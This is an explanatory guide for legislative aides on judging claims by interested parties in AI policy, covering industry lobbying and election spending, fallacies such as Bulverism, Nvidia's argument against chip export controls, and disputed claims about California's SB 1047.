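In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked people who watch AI policymaking what companies are trying to get and how they try to get it. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

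| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
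| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Several of these channels work without anyone lying. A former congressional staffer said that companies support academics who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view", which is another example of the selection effect. The staffer also said that companies prefer to argue over technical details. A legislator who accepts those terms has to rely on data the companies produce.

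Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on a model's users instead of its developer, and self-regulation in place of law. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, the form of capture that David Sacks alleges. One interviewee said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought developers were not yet pursuing such barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That second reason no longer holds, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown since.

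The interviewees disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought that some companies want to protect public health and safety. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require whatever it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. An aide can check for this by comparing the bill with the safety policy the company has already published, although the two may also match because the policy was a good one.

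Most of the 17 did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution readers against concluding that they had. To lower the risk, they recommend:

- more technical expertise inside government
- funding for universities, think tanks and auditors that does not come from AI companies
- disclosure of lobbyists' meetings and of the events they pay for
- stricter limits on jobs that officials can take after leaving government
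- earlier access for civil society groups, before anyone drafts a bill

Most interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough. Earlier access has a drawback too, because consulting more people slows down lawmaking while the technology moves fast.

These interviews are useful for learning which tactics to look out for, but the counts don't measure how much effect each tactic has. They show how many people named a tactic after seeing it on a list, and a tactic that everyone names might still change few laws. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and they left out current employees of the developers, who might have offered innocent explanations. They also looked only for harmful influence, so the study can't show how often companies' advice improves a law.

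The interviewees are also interested parties. Some work for organisations that compete with industry for legislators' attention. New funding for independent research would go to people like them, though government may well need that research anyway.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Donations came up as an important channel in only four interviews in early 2024, though another interviewee expected them to become one. AI companies and their investors have since put far more money into lobbying and elections.

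Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in Washington in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, which *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported was the most of any large technology company. Infobae gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) puts the combined total at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. POGO also calculates that the three companies spent 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

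Companies must disclose in federal filings which subjects they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Anthropic's filing listed export controls and a bill that would make data-centre companies cover electricity costs that households now pay. OpenAI's included antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. An aide who knows only how much a company spent on lobbying can't tell whether it was trying to strengthen a bill or defeat it.

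In the 2026 congressional elections, two rival networks spent heavily through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national rules. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that it not use the money for election activity. Such a gift can still free up other donations for campaigning.

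NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published after the vote, compares the results. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

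The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost.

Claims about this money need the same checking as any others. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is false, since Public First outspent Leading the Future on the figures above. It may be true that most of the money is on that side. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Meta announced plans to spend another $65 million on state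 races. But some of those donors care about taxes or cryptocurrency as well as AI, so it would be a mistake to count all of this money as spending against AI regulation.

Political donations from people at a company don't always reflect what their colleagues want. After the Bores race, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a further $25 million because many OpenAI employees objected.

Both networks have also received money that is hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that the Anthropic-backed side had received millions from donors whose names are not public. An aide can't say what an unnamed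 donor stands to gain, so she should leave that line of her list blank.

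## Separating the claim from the person who makes it

An aide who has listed what each witness stands to gain will be tempted to treat the list as a rebuttal. If a chipmaker that earns money from exports opposes export controls, she may feel she has already answered its argument. C. S. Lewis, the British novelist and critic, thought this mistake was so common that he invented a name for it, "Bulverism".

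### Bulverism and its older relatives

Lewis compared judging an argument to checking arithmetic. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he wrote that the only way to find out whether a calculation is right is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself". If the answer is wrong, it is then reasonable to ask whether wishful thinking caused the error. *Bulverism*, which he named after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, means assuming that someone is wrong and going straight to explaining why.

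In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis describes Bulverism as trying to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" and that our own side has reasons. David Sacks's charge of "fear-mongering" is Bulverism if a reader takes it as a reply to Jack Clark's worries about AI. A reply to Sacks that only points to his investments is also Bulverism.

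Logicians have older names for similar mistakes. A glossary from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill defines the *genetic fallacy* as rejecting a claim because of its origin or history. A senator commits it if she votes against a clause only because a company's lawyer drafted it. The *circumstantial ad hominem* tries to discredit a claim by pointing to the speaker's circumstances, usually their self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the legal limit. People may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but the measurements could be sound.

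### When a stake is a fair objection

*Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* notes that textbooks typically treat all attacks on the person making an argument as irrelevant. Hitchcock, who wrote the paper, and many other philosophers of argument disagree. They have a point, since it is relevant if a factory's owner wrote the studies of its pollution.

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss a woman, Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company, which she hadn't mentioned. Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a good contribution. Wilma now has to do more to support her claims, for instance by citing an investigation by an independent agency. But Bob must let her try, because if he treats her directorship as settling the question,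 no evidence she brings could count.

Bob could have criticized Wilma whatever she said. If she had called acid rain a serious problem, he could have called her a hypocrite for working for a company that causes it. Critics similarly accuse AI companies of hype when they call their products dangerous and of a cover-up when they call them safe.

*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) lists questions to ask about an ad hominem attack. In a hearing, two are especially useful: whether the speaker's argument depends on their credibility, and whether the critic concludes that the speaker is less credible or that the claim is false. In one of Walton's examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity, but the medical evidence against smoking doesn't depend on whether the parent smokes.

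Bondy (2016) argues in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* that a speaker's vested interest is a good reason to doubt their testimony, which includes the many premises that listeners accept on the speaker's word. He doubts that it can ever be a reason to doubt the step from the premises to the conclusion. If every outside audit delays a release, and a bill requires an outside audit before each release, it follows that the bill will delay releases, even when a lobbyist makes the argument.

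Bondy also notes that an argument can be good in itself and still ignore well-known arguments on the other side. A speaker's stake in the outcome is therefore a reason to look for what they left out, such as the two quick audits that the company's head of policy didn't mention.

### Argument screens off authority

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more mathematical account of why the speaker can drop out. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. But suppose both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out. The geologist now has at best a slight advantage. In symbols:

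P(claim is true | argument, speaker) = P(claim is true | argument)

Once a listener knows the argument, learning who made it does not change the probability that the claim is true. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90 per cent of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90 per cent, and learning that it is night should not change that answer, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Likewise, an expert's belief is evidence only because the expert has presumably seen good arguments.

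Yudkowsky was writing about authority, which makes people more willing to believe a speaker, but his reasoning also applies to a financial stake, which makes them less willing. A listener who has checked every step of a lobbyist's argument has little reason to trust it less because of its source.

The equation holds only if the listener can understand and check the whole argument. Yudkowsky concedes that this never quite happens, partly because experts are more likely to know of any counterevidence. The economist Robin Hanson added in a comment that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. In policy debates, listeners can usually check even less. A company's testimony about an audit bill will nearly always include something that only the company knows, such as how long its engineers would need to prepare. Listeners must take its word on that point, so its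 stake in the bill still matters.

People with a stake often know the most. Nvidia probably understands the Chinese chip market better than any senator does, and it also has the most to gain there. Scott Alexander warns in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that people can easily switch between trusting the most affected party more and trusting it less, and he expects them to choose whichever suits their side. This is harder to do if they decide how much to trust that party separately for each premise.

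### Four kinds of premise

The aide should next restate the argument in its strongest form. She should add any premise the speaker needed but forgot, and leave out exaggerations the conclusion doesn't depend on. If she refutes only a careless version, she won't know whether a careful one would succeed.

She can then sort the premises into four kinds. The examples below come from the head of policy who opposes an audit bill.

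| Kind of premise | Example | What would check it | How far his interest matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about a text | The bill requires an outside audit | Reading the bill | Hardly at all |
| Claim about present or past facts | One of our audits took a year | Records, ideally ones the company does not control | A lot if only the company has the records, otherwise little |
| Forecast | An audit would delay our next model by a year | Similar cases, his reasons, his past forecasts | A lot, because nobody can look up the answer yet |
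| Value judgement | A year's delay is too high a price for a safer model | No record can settle it, but she can ask whether he accepts similar delays elsewhere | Little, because she has to make this judgement herself |

Value judgements are easy to miss because speakers often present them as facts. Someone who says "This bill goes too far" is judging partly by how much delay they would accept for a given gain in safety. The head of policy may know far more about audits than the aide does, but that does not make him an authority on what the public should be willing to give up for them.

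### Nvidia's case against chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, spent months lobbying for looser rules as its chief executive. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), he argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors.

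Nvidia's stake in China is larger than its recent sales there, because it could hope to win back much more. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, an older generation that includes the H200. That was about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In 2021, China supplied 26 per cent of its revenue, by the count in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025).

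On 16 November 2026 the government also moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through foreign data centres. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Nvidia now expects revenue of $130 billion a quarter, so the loss would be 8 to 12 per cent of a year's revenue at that rate.

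Huang left Nvidia that month after reports of extramarital affairs. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that US authorities were investigating one of the women for possibly aiding China's spy agency. Beijing has denied trying to spy on Huang. None of this has any bearing on how good Chinese chips are, though a legislator might feel that it refutes Huang's argument. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, also defended the H200 sales, saying they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

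In its strongest form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American rules stop American companies from selling their best AI chips in China (a claim about a text).
2. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips since the rules began (a claim about present facts).
3. If the rules allowed it, China would buy enough American chips to slow that work (a forecast).
4. Without those sales, American chipmakers will grow weaker (a forecast).
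5. Selling chips around the world matters more to American leadership than denying them to Chinese AI developers (largely a value judgement).

The claim that the rules shut American chipmakers out of China is correct only for the best chips. The US government still bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, but in January 2026 it began reviewing applications to export the H200 case by case. Among other conditions, shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received.

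There is reasonable evidence that Chinese companies have worked harder. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported in December 2025 that they had stepped up development since the first bans, and that Huawei's chips were becoming good enough for many uses, though still slower than Nvidia's. Asianet Newsable reported that China was funding its chipmakers because it expected supplies to be at risk. These press reports don't show how much of the work would have happened without the bans.

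Events in 2026 partly tested the forecast that China would buy American chips instead, and the result counted against Nvidia's argument. After Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused the chips because it preferred to develop its own industry.

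Nvidia's defenders could argue that the 2022 bans taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. The bans may have done so, but if so, lifting the controls now would not undo the damage. Defenders could also argue that China would accept the newer Blackwell chips even though it held up the H200, but nobody has tested that.

So far there is little sign that losing Chinese sales weakens American chipmakers. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in a year. Hindustan Times reported in *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* that the company's $130 billion forecast for the next quarter includes no licensed Hopper sales to China. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said so many customers were waiting for Nvidia's newest chips that the November rule would not affect overall revenue either.

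Kress has an interest too, because Nvidia benefits if investors think lost Chinese sales hardly matter and if Washington thinks they matter a great deal. The past revenue figures are better evidence than either forecast, although they can't rule out harm in ten years if Chinese chipmakers win customers elsewhere.

That leaves the value judgement. A senator could accept every factual claim Nvidia makes and still support the controls, because she would rather slow down Chinese AI than sell more American chips.

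Setting aside Huang and Nvidia, the evidence supports a much more modest argument. The controls probably encouraged Chinese chipmaking, but there is no good evidence that lifting them now would slow it or that the controls have weakened Nvidia.

### A developer that wants the controls

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Its case for export controls depends on at least four premises: Chinese developers rely on American chips, the controls can stop them from getting enough, they will fall further behind as a result, and this is worth the lost chip sales.

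The first of these has support that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on banned Blackwell chips. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

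But if the study is right, it also suggests that the controls were leaking, which is a problem for the second premise. The November rule is meant to stop one of the leaks, but is too recent for anyone to know whether it works. The forecast that Chinese developers will fall further behind depends partly on how quickly Chinese chips improve. The speed of that improvement is also the main uncertainty in Nvidia's argument, so a committee that hears from both companies would do well to ask an independent chip engineer about it.

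The two companies also seem to mean different things by American leadership. In their arguments, Nvidia measures it mainly by chip sales, while Anthropic measures it by who has the best AI models. Each measure is based on the product the company sells. A senator who cares more about something else, such as keeping the chips out of Chinese weapons, would have to judge the controls by that instead.

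## Checking claims about a bill against its text: California's SB 1047

Readers can check a claim about what a bill requires by reading the bill, without trusting anyone. California's SB 1047 is a good bill to practise on because both sides made many such claims about it in 2024, and the legislature kept changing the text while they argued. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), Newsom was concerned about which models it covered. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

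### What the bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered two kinds of model:

- models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost above $100 million
- models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million

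Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not release a model that posed such a risk. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

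The legislature amended the bill ten times, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the versions by date. The table shows how the most disputed provisions changed. Its entries for 20 June use the wording proposed two days earlier in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

| Version | Safety standard | Copies the developer had to be able to shut down | Cost test | Penalty for lying in a certification |
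|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities, to earn an exemption | Apparently those held by any "person" | None | Perjury |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" | Those held by the developer or a data-centre operator, with an exception for some licences | $100 million | Perjury |
| 20 June | "Reasonable assurance" | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | $100 million for training, none for fine-tuning | Perjury |
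| Final | "Reasonable care" | Models and derivatives the developer controls | $100 million for training, $10 million for fine-tuning | Civil liability |

Two days before the veto, the think tank Brookings published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an analysis of what opponents had got wrong. It identifies four claims as the most significant.

### "Prove" that a model is safe

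On 19 June, Anjney Midha wrote in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for a list of dangerous purposes. Midha was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

The version in force that day, which was two weeks old, required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Midha's claim was therefore false. His own firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), quoted that definition six weeks later in a letter to Wiener that made a much better objection. The definition ruled out certainty but gave developers no other guidance on how much assurance was enough.

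Researchers at Caltech made a similar claim, calling it "virtually impossible" to rule out every catastrophic use. They were right about the difficulty, but the bill did not require this. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) in June complained that developers would have to "guarantee" their models against misuse before training began. The letter was describing an optional exemption from most of the bill's duties, open to developers that could give assurance in advance that a model would lack dangerous capabilities. Any other developer could still train its model by following the safety rules.

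The exemption was badly designed, though, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, also found the exemption confusing and proposed removing it.

The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) quoted the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility" from the bill. The association posted the letter in August, two months after the legislature dropped that wording. It may have written the letter earlier, so an aide should find out when before accusing anyone of misquoting the bill. Even the old wording did not impose the requirement the association feared, that a model be "entirely free of potential hazards".

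### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

In June, Y Combinator, which invests small sums in many new companies, organised a letter in which start-ups warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Y Combinator stood to lose if the bill hurt the companies it had invested in, and it owned part of OpenAI.

Y Combinator's claim about perjury was false. Both June versions required a senior officer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying. In California, a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know to be false. As Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrong predictions and good-faith mistakes are not perjury. The 5 June version also excused honest errors about the exemption if the developer reported them within 30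 days of finishing training.

Wiener went too far when he also called an Andreessen Horowitz statement misleading. The firm had said that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". The California Legislature's summary of the 5 June version stated that the bill expanded the crime of perjury, so the firm's sentence was accurate.

In its August letter the firm accepted that perjury requires knowledge, but argued that the duty would still frighten honest people. Officers would have to swear to judgements, such as the "magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, and might fear prosecution for omitting a remote harm. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less useful. Brookings reports a related worry that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against a company. An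 honest officer would have had a strong defence, but even a successful defence in a criminal case is expensive.

### The "kill switch" and open-weight models

Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, claimed that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot control a model once other people have downloaded it. She also had a commercial interest, since Andreessen Horowitz had invested in World Labs, a start-up she co-founded that year.

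When Li came out against the bill, its text, as amended on 20 June, required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies. A downloaded copy could therefore be read as a derivative outside the developer's control, which the shutdown requirement did not cover. But it could also be read as still "a covered model", a phrase that was not limited to models the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz read the clause the second way. Brookings concludes that it is unclear whether Li misrepresented the bill, which seems fair. The legislature resolved the ambiguity in August by adding "controlled by a developer" to the first phrase as well.

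Brookings is less reliable on the earlier versions of the bill, which it says unambiguously required developer control. Before 5 June, the definition seems to have included copies in the possession of "a person", which could mean anybody.

Even on Li's reading, the duty applied only to covered models, and no publicly released model had yet been trained with 10^26 operations. The clause might have stopped companies from openly releasing their largest future models, but it could not have ended open-source AI.

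Besides the shutdown clause, developers of open-weight models had reason to worry that a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It adds that existing negligence law may already have exposed developers to similar claims.

### Start-ups and academics

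Li also said the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned of severe penalties for new developers. Brookings thinks this may have been the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill.

The objection had some merit until 5 June. Before then, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. Smaller companies could have reached that performance more cheaply each year. The 5 June amendment deleted the performance test and added the $100 million test, so models trained with 10^26 operations would no longer be covered once they cost less than that to train.

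Two weeks later, Midha said the new test had "the same fundamental flaws". He asked whether the $100 million would include researchers' salaries and the cost of data. The amended text excluded both, because it counted only the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices.

His interviewer added that a 1990s Macintosh had enough computing power for the bill to regulate it as a national security threat. This claim confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations used to train a model. According to Andreessen Horowitz's letter, an iPhone 14 can perform 15.8 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it would take about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

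The firm claimed in its letter that "the bill applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". This was literally correct on 2 August, because the bill did not yet have a cost threshold for fine-tuning. But it did have a computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The firm also said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. That was wrong, because the duties fell on developers, and someone who fine-tuned a model became its developer only above that computing threshold. The firm also counted three existing models as exceeding the fine-tuning threshold, but their developers had trained them from scratch, and the threshold for that was more than three times as high.

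So the claim was false for academics and nearly all start-ups. It was true for a few rich start-ups, because the bill exempted models that were cheap to train, regardless of the company's size. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several start-ups it had invested in had each raised well over $100 million to train models.

### The opponents' best arguments

The opponents had a respectable case that did not depend on any of the false claims. Part of it was that developers could not tell what the bill required of them. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes Meta executive Rob Sherman telling lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist". Brookings concedes that methods for testing what a model can do were still developing. A company might have tested its model thoroughly and still not known whether a court would find the tests adequate.

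Another good argument was that developers could be held responsible for models other people had modified. Under the 16 May version, someone could modify another company's model indefinitely and the original developer would stay liable, which Brookings counts as a real problem. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, accurately quoted a clause from that spring that counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model.

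Later versions of the bill moved responsibility to whoever did enough fine-tuning, but the Assembly committee doubted that this solved the problem. OpenAI said its models began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning could therefore change a model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth as much text as its original training, but responsibility moved only when fine-tuning used nearly a third as much computing power as that training. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all the fine-tuning below that threshold. The final text still left the original developer responsible below the threshold, though only for taking reasonable care.

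Midha also argued that the law should punish people who misuse models and impose "zero liability at the model layer". His firm added that building biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks were already crimes. The argument is strongest when a model has many harmless uses and the user alone decides to do harm. It is weaker for attacks that could kill thousands, because prosecution comes too late and the developer may have been the only company able to prevent the attack. Whether the argument holds depends on how much help the models give attackers and on how much delay or cost people would accept to reduce the risk, and neither can be settled by reading the bill.

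The bill would also have let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, revise the computing thresholds every year from 2027. Andreessen Horowitz exaggerated when it said the process had no requirements, because the revisions had to reflect scientific evidence and the office could not change the $100 million test. But until August the bill had no dollar test for fine-tuning, so the office could have lowered the computing threshold for fine-tuning far enough to cover small companies. This is a much better version of the start-up argument than the one most opponents made.

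### The supporters' claims

Brookings lists only the opponents' errors, but supporters made some too. Wiener, who had his name on the bill and wanted it to pass, called it a "light touch" approach in his letter of 1 July. That is largely a value judgement, but the text shows which requirements he was calling light. As he said, developers would not have needed a licence. But under the June text, they would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model from 2028 onwards. They would also have had to publish a uniform price list for commercial access to their models, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

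Several of his factual statements were wrong on the day he made them:

- He wrote that only models costing over $100 million to train were covered. Fine-tuned models had no cost test at the time, and elsewhere in the same letter he mentioned that heavy fine-tuning could also bring a developer under the bill.
- He wrote that a recent amendment had made the limit on the shutdown duty "crystal clear". That was the amendment that left "a covered model" unqualified.
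- He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The committee's analysis, two weeks earlier, listed an imminent threat to public safety as sufficient.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, was right to reject Y Combinator's claim that the bill wouldn't cover companies outside California. But he said it applied to developers doing business in the state, and Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that the text didn't require a developer to do business there.

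Supporters said the August amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division. The amendments did remove the office, but they transferred its power to revise the computing thresholds to the state's Government Operations Agency, which would also have written binding rules for audits. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve both the revisions and the rules. A start-up founder who heard that the division was gone might have wrongly concluded that no state body could change the thresholds.

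### Who got the bill changed

According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, Meta had "concerns" and IBM opposed it outright. No large technology company had publicly supported it at that point. This is evidence against Midha's description of the bill as "blatant regulatory capture", since the companies that were supposed to benefit were trying to weaken or stop it.

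Anthropic, which expected to train covered models, asked that the attorney general lose the power to sue over careless safety practices before any harm was imminent. The legislature largely agreed, and Brookings thinks the change significantly weakened the bill. But Brookings overstates the change by describing lawsuits before that point as impossible. The final text tied the largest fines to harm or imminent danger, but listed court orders separately, without that condition. Zvi, who supported the bill, also reads it in *Guide to SB 1047* as allowing such orders against a developer that fails to take reasonable care.

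After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company's change of position is some evidence that its objection was sincere, but the amendments also reduced Anthropic's legal risk.

The false claims probably changed the bill too. Brookings thinks the talk of "proving" safety helped get the "reasonable assurance" standard removed. Its replacement, "reasonable care", was probably less demanding, but courts have applied it for centuries, so developers could more easily predict what it meant. The legislature also replaced perjury penalties for false statements with civil liability. Brookings doubts that this made much difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury.

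An amendment is weak evidence that critics had read the bill correctly. Legislators may amend a bill in response to a false claim because that is easier than correcting thousands of people. Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Comparing the bill's wording before and after the change is more reliable. The August change to the shutdown clause filled a real gap, but the jail claim was already false before the legislature removed the perjury clause.

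An aide who hears a claim like this should find out when the speaker made it and read the version of the bill that was current that day. If the claim doesn't match, she should check the earlier versions, because the speaker may have read one of those. A claim that matches none of them may still be an honest mistake, since legal drafting is hard to follow and even the bill's author got parts of it wrong. An honest mistake is much less likely if the speaker repeats the claim after someone has shown them the text.

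## Reading research and evidence supplied by interested parties

When a witness cites a clinical trial or a survey of 200 companies that his own side paid for, a legislative aide has to judge it without being able to rerun it. A funder who wants a helpful result seldom needs to make up the numbers.

### How funding tilts results without fabrication

Suppose a company that sells AI tutoring software pays for a study of how well it works. The researchers could record every number honestly and still flatter the product, because somebody has to make these choices:

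- The question could be whether pupils like the software or whether they learn more from it.
- The comparison could be with pupils who have no tutor or with pupils who have a human one.
- The outcome measure could be the software's own quizzes or a national exam.
- The company could run four studies and publish only the two that went well.
- The summary could describe a gain of two marks out of 100 as "transformed learning".

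Medicine has the best measurements of how much such choices matter, because most clinical trial reports name the funder. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

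| What the review compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour it | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies got favourable results 1.27 times as often as independent ones. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The review had only four papers on harmful side effects, and its estimate for them was too imprecise to be useful.

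Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others at properly assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping track of those patients, and reporting all their outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. An aide who scored the studies for quality might therefore have trusted the sponsored ones slightly more.

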